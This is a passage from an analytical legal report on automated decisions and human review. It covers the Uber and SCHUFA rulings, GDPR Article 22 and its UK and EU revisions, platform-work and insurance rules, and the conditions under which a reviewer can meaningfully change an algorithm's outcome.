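Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

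### Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam courts

In SCHUFA, the court treated an earlier stage of the process, which involved no human, as the decision. The courts in the Uber drivers' cases examined what the humans at the end of the process had contributed.

The drivers' first win was a default judgment, so it did little to test what counts as a solely automated decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order to restore several drivers' accounts within a week, because Uber had deactivated them by solely automated decisions. Uber hadn't defended the case, so the court ruled without hearing Uber's account of how it made the decisions.

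Four drivers brought a second case, which Uber did defend. Uber's systems had flagged them for suspected fraud, and the company told them it had closed their accounts because they had broken its terms. The law firm BDK Advokati notes in *Uber judgment* that Uber called the decisions final, with no possibility of reactivation. The drivers lost a large part of their income, and according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, there had been no personal contact.

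The drivers' claim to an explanation depended largely on whether Uber's staff had really made the decisions, because the GDPR lets people demand meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion and that a specialist team then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted that account in March 2021.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wasn't persuaded that Uber's reviewers had treated their reviews as more than a formality. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act". The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

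Uber therefore had to tell the drivers which factors had counted and roughly how much, according to ADCU, a drivers' union that backed the case. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers, and ADCU put the resulting penalties at €584,000.

For other decision subjects, the most useful part of the ruling is that Uber had to explain how its review worked. A deactivated driver can't know whether a reviewer spent an hour on the file or two seconds, but Uber could, and it lost when it didn't give the court enough detail. For the same reason, the ruling doesn't establish how much a reviewer has to contribute, and a company with better records of the same process might have won.

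### The €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a separate complaint about Uber with the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

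The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. They also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to the French authority's notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), all of these counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automation, and PPC Land notes that the authority did not say how much of it was for each violation.

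Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. TechSpot reports that Uber describes the policies as historical.

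The company and the authority contradict each other about what happened in permanent deactivations, and a court will have to look at the records. The point about brief suspensions is that their effect may have been too small for Article 22, not that a human took part. The French authority answers that a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything from the platform. How convincing this is probably depends on how long the block lasted, and suspensions that were "usually brief" may have included some longer ones.

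The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine came to 1.85% of that, and the GDPR allows up to 4%, or about €1.78 billion here. Dividing the fine by 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, but this overstates the amount per affected driver, because the 126 covers only one year out of five and leaves out everyone Uber suspended temporarily.

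The authority accepts that the violations have ended, but that doesn't make the earlier ones lawful. Drivers could dispute a suspension, but the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. A review that starts after the driver has lost income doesn't change who made the original decision.

Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published the notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. The fine may well shrink or disappear. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

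Despite its size, the fine is less informative about human reviewers than the 2023 judgment, because the authority found that no human was involved and so didn't need to decide whether one had done enough. If Uber shows on appeal that employees did look at the permanent deactivations, the court will have to consider what they contributed, an argument Uber has already lost once.

### The British test

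The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement ...". EU law leaves this test to guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

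The words "in the taking of the decision" matter for a chain of automated decisions because a person who examines a refusal only after it has been sent was not involved in taking it. Ruta's original refusal would therefore also be solely automated under British law, and her clerk could be relevant only to the appeal.

Classifying a decision as automated has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. In most cases, British controllers may now let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell people about it, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Since admitting to automation brings duties but usually no ban, a British company has less to gain from a token reviewer than an EU company does, though it may still prefer to avoid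 the duties.

The law is less clear about what makes human involvement meaningful. The ICO has drafted guidance on the new rules, but only courts can give a binding interpretation. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of process do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to protect people from sham reviews, or to approve a process that a court would have rejected.

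The new test doesn't help a candidate who has no idea that a manager only glanced at the application. Employers may also fail to apply it, since many of those the ICO interviewed probably didn't realise they were relying on solely automated decisions.

### The EU's unfinished rewrite

The EU may change Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which controllers may make decisions by software alone, and would settle a dispute about the contract exception.

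That exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, and WP251 interprets the word strictly. A controller has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. WP251 gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which might qualify because it may be unable to draw up a shortlist without software. A firm with 50 applications would struggle to qualify, because a person could read them all. Under the Commission's text, the exception would no longer be ruled out because a person could have made the decision.

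EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have shared some of this concern. By March 2026 a draft compromise had apparently dropped the new structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The next draft restored part of the Commission's idea in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the law's preamble. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining the draft, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions, but under the recital, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if software isn't the only way to make it. Recitals guide courts but can't override the articles, so this is a weaker version of the Commission's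 change.

| Rule | Starting point for significant decisions by software alone | Does the contract exception apply if a person could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Forbidden, with exceptions | Doubtful |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Allowed under listed conditions | It can |
| Council draft, April 2026 | Forbidden, with exceptions | It can, according to a recital |
| UK law now | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Usually no exception needed |

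The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only when the Parliament also has a position, which it did not yet have in late October, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two of its committees had published a joint draft in June that, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier text. The Parliament was still discussing the package in November, so the present Article 22 continues to apply.

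PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's text. This is probably right for one argument. Uber could have had people check suspected fraud before it suspended anyone, and today that makes it hard to call automatic suspension necessary. Under the new text, that alone would not be enough for Uber to lose. The company would still have to show that the suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, and to have informed the drivers properly.

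The dispute over the Omnibus is about when the law should allow software to decide alone. It does little to clarify whether a decision with a token human reviewer counts as one made by software alone, so that would still depend on guidelines and judgments like the one from Amsterdam. If the exceptions become easier to use, though, fewer controllers will need a token reviewer.

Another part of the package may matter more to people in the drivers' position. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to past workplace cases, including Uber's. Under these changes, an employer could refuse a worker's request for personal data by arguing that the worker wanted it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute.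 The institute represents trade unions and has an interest in the outcome. But the four drivers' case began with a request for information, and without an answer they would have had little evidence to give a court about what Uber's reviewers did.

### Proving that an official did not decide

Canadian visa applicants have repeatedly faced this problem of proof. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visits, study and temporary work. Chinook takes information from the department's main case system and displays it in a spreadsheet, so an officer can work through many applications without opening each one in the main system. It also helps officers generate reasons for refusal from standard wording.

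The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions, and that an officer decides every case. Applicants suspect that some officers do little more than approve rows in a table. Much of what the public knows about the tool comes from an affidavit that the department filed in *Ocran v Canada* (2022). Chinook does not keep officers' working notes after they finish with a file, so the final reasons go into the main system but most of the record of how an officer reached them is lost.

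Suppose two students receive identical letters saying that the officer doubted they would leave Canada after their studies. One officer read the whole application for 15 minutes before choosing that sentence, while the other looked at a row for 20 seconds. The official record could be the same in both cases, so neither student could tell from it which review they got.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian man argued that an officer's decision to refuse him a work permit rested on artificial intelligence, in the form of the Chinook software. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which is more than the department concedes, but thought this made no difference because the issue was whether the decision was reasonable on the record.

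This approach does give applicants some protection. If the standard wording doesn't address an important document, a court can set the refusal aside as unreasonable without knowing how long the officer spent on it. Canadian courts have overturned many visa refusals because the reasons given were poor. An applicant is usually better off challenging the reasons than challenging the use of the spreadsheet. The approach helps less when nobody weighed the case but the written reasons are adequate, because generated text can be reasonable.

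Canadian federal law has no equivalent of Article 22 for these decisions, so the Federal Court didn't have to determine how much the officer had contributed. Article 22 required the Amsterdam court to consider that question, and it held the lack of an explanation against Uber. In Canada, an applicant who wants to show that no human really made the decision has to provide the evidence, but the department doesn't keep the notes that would be most useful.

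## May a machine hear an appeal against a machine's decision?

A machine may often hear the appeal, at least at first. Data protection law in the EU and Britain lets many people ask for human intervention after a fully automated decision, but it does not clearly stop a controller from using software to answer appeals from people who don't ask for a human. The rules for online platforms, gig work and health insurance are stricter in some respects, and each requires a human at a different stage.

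### Article 22(3): a human on request

A controller that lets software decide alone under the contract or consent exception must, under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, give the person "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", along with the rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision (quoted in Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR*).

Only the first of these rights mentions a human. Suppose an online lender's software refuses a loan to Marek, who agreed to an automated decision when he applied. He replies that the software missed his second job. The lender must have a person look at his case if he asks for one, but if he says only that the decision is wrong, nothing in the article clearly prevents a second program from answering him.

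Sarra pointed out that the program's answer would itself be an automated decision, so the lender would need an exception for it too. The lender would struggle to show that automating the appeal is necessary for a contract if it gets a few appeals a day and an employee could read them. Sarra expected consent to be the most common basis, but consent also looks weak if the lender collects it on the application form, because Marek would be agreeing to an automated appeal before he knew there was anything to dispute.

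Ruta has a weaker claim to human intervention than Marek, because her agency would have to rely on a statute, and Article 22(3) does not list minimum rights for decisions authorised that way. The statute must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify them. Sarra argued that people must still be able to give their view and contest the decision, because these are fundamental rights. He seriously doubted whether human intervention is one. He also noted that someone refused by the state can already go to court. A statute might therefore send Ruta's appeal to software, as long as it let her make her case.

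### Article 22C: the same right without the word "meaningful"

Ruta would be better off on this point in Britain. Article 22C, in *Rights of the data subject*, covers significant decisions made by software alone, whether or not a statute authorises them. The controller must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and "enable the data subject to obtain human intervention". As in the EU, the human intervenes after the decision and on request. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

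British law uses the word "meaningful" when it defines which decisions are automated, but not when it describes the human who reviews them. Parliament did use it in a parallel rule for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), these bodies may withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, applying them would harm an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves with "meaningful human involvement in the reconsideration". The law therefore sets a more explicit standard for reviewing a decision that a suspect may never hear about than for the "human intervention" a loan applicant can request.

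A court might infer that Parliament meant the loan applicant to get less. It might also hold that a token review is not an intervention. The regulator, the ICO, takes that view in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which says human intervention "cannot be tokenistic". The reviewer should have authority to change the decision, see the original facts the system used, and consider any new evidence from the person. Spot checks don't count, because the person affected does not initiate them. The controller normally has a month to respond and should record how the human reviewed the decision.

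Ruta's clerk, who never saw the payslip, would fail this test. But the test is still a draft, and the ICO (2026) stopped taking comments on it on 29 May. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess "any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied", which seems to allow a program to reconsider the case first and a person to approve the result. Ministers could close that gap by adding to the safeguards by regulation or by declaring a particular measure inadequate.

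### Complaints about removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement in appeals even if the user doesn't ask for it. When a user complains about a removal or suspension, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The original removal can still be fully automatic.

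It is less clear whether a person has to look at each complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) published an argument that "supervision" could allow staff a higher-level role, in which they might set the software's thresholds and check samples of its work while most users get an answer that no human has seen. The preamble doesn't settle the point. It requires complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used", according to Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 58*, but human review of a system need not mean that a person reviews each complaint.

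The second half of Article 20(6) supports the opposite reading. It applies to the decisions themselves, and if software handled a complaint from start to finish, the decision seems to have been solely automated. This seems the better reading, but it might produce only cursory human review, because a large platform can afford to have someone glance at every complaint. About 200 people working seven hours a day, every day, could give a minute to each of the 15.4 million complaints that TikTok decided in half a year. Ten minutes each would take about 2,000 people.

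Two official investigations have dealt with the more basic question of whether users can complain properly at all. EUbusiness reported that in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, Meta denies any breach and says it has changed its appeals tools since the Digital Services Act came into force. If the Commission is right, a moderator could carefully review every appeal and still not learn why the user thought the removal was wrong. In Ireland, the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported, and whether X's complaints system is easy to use.

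### Drivers and couriers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who get work through apps, including the self-employed. It is the only one of these European rules that requires a human to be involved before the harm is done. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". A platform that suspended drivers automatically and offered a review later, as the Dutch authority says Uber did, would break this rule however good the review was.

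The directive also avoids the main weakness of Article 22. Workers have a right to an explanation of any decision "taken or supported" by an automated system, so a platform can't escape that duty by adding a human at the end of the process. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

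Who must carry out the review is less certain. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews requires only a reply from "the digital labour platform". The contact person must have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but not necessarily to change it. If software docks a courier's pay for a late delivery, and this is less serious than a suspension, no human has to make the decision, and a platform could argue that software may also write the reply. The heading counts against this argument, as does the Commission's description of the directive as giving "access to human review of significant decisions", in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. National laws could settle the matter by requiring a human to carry out the review.

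The deadlines can also conflict. A platform that has infringed a worker's rights must correct the decision within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from receiving a complaint to reply. If a driver complains ten days after a suspension, the platform can reply on day 24 and still be on time, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

Most workers can't use these rights yet. The directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and until they do, a driver generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that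 Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court, but employers' groups have asked it to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether it will.

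The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a global treaty on the same subject, is vaguer. It gives platform workers a review of suspensions and unpaid wages on request, with "appropriate human involvement", but doesn't specify what the human must do. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, adopted it in June. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027.

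Employees outside the platform economy have fewer such rights, although their managers use similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers, and 79% on average in the European countries covered, worked at firms that used at least one such tool. Article 22 may not cover a warehouse worker if a manager dismisses them on a program's recommendation, because a human took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act gives some workers a right to an explanation, but not the treaty's full sequence of explanation, challenge and review. The article argues that the treaty could serve as a benchmark for other workplaces, but accepts that not every safeguard for couriers belongs in a conventional firm.

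### Refusals of treatment in California and Arizona

These two American states regulate who may first refuse treatment more than who hears the appeal. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If an insurer rejects an appeal because it still considers the treatment unnecessary, the same wording seems to require that a clinician make that decision too.

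Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually before the insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation request as not medically necessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches without opening the files. A doctor who did that could hardly comply with either law. But both laws allow software to approve requests, choose which ones a doctor sees, and prepare the file. Many patients also fall outside these laws, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans and most self-funded employer health plans.

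### What a signature can cover

| Rule | When a human must act | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | After the decision, if the person asks | Decide first, and perhaps answer a challenge that doesn't request a human |
| UK, Article 22C | After the decision, if the person asks | Much the same |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | When the platform decides a complaint, perhaps only as a supervisor | Remove the post and propose an answer to the complaint |
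| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Before a suspension or termination | Flag the worker and recommend the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11(2) | Unclear, despite the heading "Human review" | Draft the reply, and arguably decide the review |
| California SB 1120 | Before a refusal on medical grounds | Approve requests, sort them and summarise the file |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Before a refusal on medical grounds | Much the same |

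None of these rules clearly forbids using software to summarise an appeal, recommend a decision and draft the reply. Suppose Ruta's agency gives its clerk software that does all three. The summary reads: "Claimant disputes income. Payslip total matches payment record. Recommend rejection." The software attaches a polite letter. The clerk reads both, sees that they agree, and signs.

If each rule applied to this appeal, the clerk would most easily satisfy those that specify only who decides. A human being took the decision, as the Platform Work Directive requires, and a member of staff supervised it, as the Digital Services Act requires. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy, because the clerk relied only on a recommendation. But if the clerk had glanced at one other document, the agency might be able to argue that the reliance was not "sole". The clerk would clearly fail under the ICO's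 draft and California's law, which both specify what the reviewer has to consider, because the clerk read only a summary of the payslip.

A rule about what the reviewer must read is therefore harder to satisfy just by signing a letter. It is also harder to enforce, because the signed letter looks the same whether or not the reviewer did the reading. A court can ask the controller to explain what its reviewers did, as the Amsterdam court asked Uber, but only if someone brings a case. The Platform Work Directive helps by letting courts order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence.

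But banning the assistant would be a mistake. A better assistant might have written that Ruta said the payment covered two months and that the payslip listed March separately. The clerk could then have corrected the refusal in the minute available. The rules don't distinguish between good and bad summaries.

### Why Sarra thinks a human is not enough

Sarra's argument starts from the text of Article 22(3), which lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision as separate rights. Contesting must therefore add something to the other two, and it would add nothing if it meant only that a person looks at the case again.

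He found the extra content in the history of the word. In Roman law, *litis contestatio* was the stage at which the two sides publicly fixed what they were disputing, so that a judge could decide it. On this view, contesting a decision opens a procedure that ends in a judgment, with the right to be heard, to present evidence, and to receive a decision from someone "equidistant" from the two sides. Human intervention alone guarantees none of these rights, since an employee could confirm Marek's refusal without reading his letter.

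The procedure also determines what kind of explanation Marek should get. A list of factors and weights would show him how the software reached its result. But if his complaint is that the lender ignores second jobs, he needs to know why, and only the lender can answer that. Sarra concluded that no explanation is adequate in the abstract, because what a person needs to know depends on what they dispute.

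This matters in practice because once an employee has confirmed Marek's refusal, the lender can say that a human has now decided, so Article 22 no longer applies and Marek has lost his right to contest. A company could exploit this by telling a well-qualified employee to confirm everything. Sarra answered that a decision is still the machine's if a reviewer merely confirms it, so the right to contest remains, and that a reviewer makes a new decision only by changing the original.

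That distinction deals with the worst abuse but leaves an odd gap. If the reviewer offered Marek a 50-euro loan instead of refusing him, the decision would have changed, and he might lose his right to contest it under Article 22.

The argument from Roman law is the weakest step, because the GDPR is equally binding in many languages. The German version, for example, uses *Anfechtung*, an ordinary legal word for a challenge that doesn't have the same history. The argument from the three separate rights doesn't depend on Roman law. The demand for an equidistant decision is also hard to meet inside a company, since the lender pays whoever hears the appeal. Applied strictly, this demand would disqualify most internal reviews, including careful ones.

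Sarra's case that a human is not sufficient is stronger than his case that a human is necessary. He doubted that software could handle a contest because each one concerns a single person's situation, while software works from statistical generalisations. Language models can now answer a letter like Marek's point by point, which makes this doubt harder to defend in its original form. But a fluent answer does not prove that an exchange took place. If the system, or an employee, settled on the rejection first and then wrote a reply to each of Marek's arguments, none of them could have changed the outcome.

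### When correcting a figure is enough

Some appeals don't need an exchange of reasons. Suppose an employee had typed Ruta's monthly income as 11,000 euros when it was 1,100. She sends her payslip, and a program reads the right figure, reruns the test and grants the claim within a minute. She and the agency agree on the rule and now on her income, so a hearing would only delay the money she needs for rent.

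Sarra's account can accommodate this. He ordered the safeguards from information, the lowest, to a full contest, the highest, and left the choice to the person affected. The GDPR gives people a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, but correcting the data does not change a refusal based on it, so a person or program still has to decide the claim again.

The payment record in Ruta's actual appeal contained no mistake, though the case looks similar. The dispute was about which month the money belonged to. A program that read the pay period would have granted the claim, again without any exchange. The agency's program compared only the totals, so it found nothing to correct. Deciding whether an appeal needs only a correction is itself a judgment, and in her case software got it wrong.

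This suggests letting software accept corrections but not reject appeals. If new data settles the matter in Ruta's favour, the program grants the claim. If it doesn't, a person has to read and answer her appeal. The agency would lose some money to forged payslips, but it could limit the loss by checking a sample. The idea works less well for online platforms, where restoring one user's post may harm the person it attacks. California and Arizona already have a similar rule for insurers, whose software may approve a treatment but may not refuse it on medical grounds.

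## What does a reviewer need in order to change an outcome, and how can that be tested?

If software may grant appeals but not reject them, a person has to read every appeal that the software can't grant. This review would have helped Ruta only if the reviewer could find out which month she had earned the money in and was free to act on the answer. Several data protection authorities have tried to specify what a reviewer needs to do this.

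One of the more detailed attempts is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority for people who design or carry out reviews. The authority published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Its four parts cover the human (what a person can add to the software's work), technology and design (how the screen influences that person), process (when and under what pressure the review happens), and governance (whether the organisation keeps responsibility for the result).

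The draft is not meant as a checklist, because some of its questions won't fit every process. According to the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the tool also doesn't settle when an outcome counts as a "decision". Even so, the Dutch questions overlap considerably with the criteria of the Spanish authority and of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Together they support six conditions.

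### Authority to override without a penalty

Some people in a process have no authority to change its outcome. AEPD gives the example of a prison officer in a parole case where a judge relies partly on an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer must carry out the judge's decision but cannot change it or the prediction.

More often, reviewers have formal authority that they can't use in practice. The Dutch draft describes a manager who gets an automated email alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert belongs to someone else, but nobody has ever explained how to correct the system.

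The draft also partly explains why Polish job centre clerks feared overriding their profiling software. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change. One clerk recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

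EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sensibly recommends recording and analysing every override, since an organisation can't learn from overrides it doesn't know about. But a record of every change frightened the Polish clerks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm. It thinks controllers should check the quality of reviews without punishing people for honest mistakes.

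It would probably help if confirming a decision took the same work as changing it. If Ruta's clerk had been required to name the document that settled the case before clicking either "Confirm" or "Change", confirming would not have been the easier choice, and the clerk would have noticed that the screen showed no such document.

The EDPS checklist goes further and asks for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. A clerk who spends a morning reviewing cases and finds three refusals caused by late wages can correct them, but only pausing the system protects the people whose refusals are about to go out.

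### Information the system did not have

A reviewer who sees only what the software saw can catch errors in its reasoning but can add little else. Most of the examples in the Dutch draft involve small facts that the software has no field for. In one, an algorithm flags a very large amount as possible fraud, and a person sees that someone misplaced a comma. In another, an address is missing because the authorities keep it secret for the person's protection. In a third, a warehouse worker clocked in late after a dentist's appointment.

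AEPD goes further, saying the reviewer should be able to learn how the controller collected the input data and what context the system left out. In Ruta's case, either piece of information would have pointed the clerk to the pay period.

More information is not always better. The Dutch draft notes that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and that asking the person for more can be a burden or even do harm. The order in which a reviewer sees the information also matters. Someone who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will tend to let it influence how they read the rest of the file, and a score in red may have a similar effect.

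An explanation of the output does not make up for missing evidence either. The EDPS report describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with recommendations from a machine. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A clear explanation, that 2,200 is more than 1,500, would not have helped Ruta's clerk find the mistake.

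### Competence in the subject and in the tool

Reviewers need to know how to make the decision themselves and have some idea of how the software makes it and where it tends to fail. The Dutch draft points out that a reviewer who doesn't understand the algorithm would have to redo the entire assessment to judge its output. In specialised fields such as medicine, one person may be unable to master both the subject and the software, so the draft suggests a team.

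EDPS gives an example from the Basque Country, where police officers and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and were unsure how much weight to give the scores. They sometimes followed the tool uncritically.

Subject expertise may not be enough for a reviewer to overrule an algorithm's score. In another Dutch example, an experienced recruiter interviews a candidate and doubts that the person can lead, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interview may well be better evidence, but the recruiter will find an impression harder to defend than a score.

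Ruta's clerk would not need a long course, but would need to know that the benefit counts wages in the month a person earned them and that the software compares only totals. EDPS cites research showing that people who encounter real system failures during training show less automation bias, so a case like Ruta's would probably teach clerks more than a general warning about trusting machines. In its checklist, EDPS also tells organisations to reconsider their review procedures whenever the system changes. For example, if the supplier fixes the problem with pay periods, clerks who learned to look for it will be checking for the wrong thing.

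Training may also be a legal duty. The Dutch draft cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

### Enough time for each case

AEPD illustrates the problem of time with the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. In an eight-hour day, that is about 21 pages a minute, which is faster than anyone can read, however well qualified or independent they are.

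A controller can do the same sum before it hires anyone. Suppose an agency has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, 20 days a month. Together they have 5 × 6 × 60 × 20 = 36,000 minutes. If the 100,000 cases in the earlier example all arrive in one month, the time for each depends on how many the agency sends to a person:

| What people review | Cases | Average time for each |
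|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | 22 seconds |
| Disagreements, if the two systems' errors are independent | 9,500 | 3.8 minutes |
| Disagreements, if the error correlation is 0.5 | 4,750 | 7.6 minutes |

Even 7.6 minutes is too short if fetching and reading a payslip takes 10. The agency would need seven reviewers to spend 10 minutes on each of the 4,750 escalated cases, and 139 to do the same for all 100,000. Escalation is therefore the only affordable way to give anyone a proper review here, but it leaves the 2,625 errors on which the systems agree unreviewed.

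The agency could set aside a tenth of the budget, or 3,600 minutes, for a random sample of agreed cases. At 10 minutes each, that covers 360 cases, of which about 10 would be wrong. The reviewers would still have 6.8 minutes for each escalated case. Correcting 10 of 2,625 errors would barely reduce the total, but the agency could estimate from the sample that between 1.5% and 5% of its agreed decisions are wrong.

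Performance targets can undo a budget like this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and flagged supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices processed. The EDPS checklist instead recommends a maximum number of cases per shift. Under a maximum, a reviewer who finishes one file quickly can spend the time saved on a harder one rather than just getting another.

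### A place in the process before the harm

A review can meet every condition described so far and still come too late. AEPD mentions decisions about boarding a flight or entering an event, which may take effect before anyone can step in. A careful reviewer who looks at a boarding refusal the next morning can apologise and perhaps arrange compensation, but the passenger has already missed the flight. EDPS makes a similar point about systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may release a wrongly identified suspect after a review, but can't undo the arrest.

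How much delay is acceptable depends on the decision. A week's delay in correcting a shop's loyalty discount does little damage, but the same delay could put Ruta, whose rent is due, into arrears.

Even before a decision takes effect, a reviewer can also come in too late to think freely, because the software has already reached a conclusion. The Dutch draft contrasts software that labels a pupil a "slacker", leaving the teacher to argue against a verdict, with software that presents data and leaves the conclusion to a person. The draft accepts that a thorough analysis of a finished output can still be meaningful. That seems right, but it takes more effort and confidence than forming a view from the evidence.

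### Independence from the first decision

AEPD warns that an organisation's investment in a system may discourage staff from questioning it. It also mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute. A clerk allowed five overrides a month could not help a sixth person with a good case.

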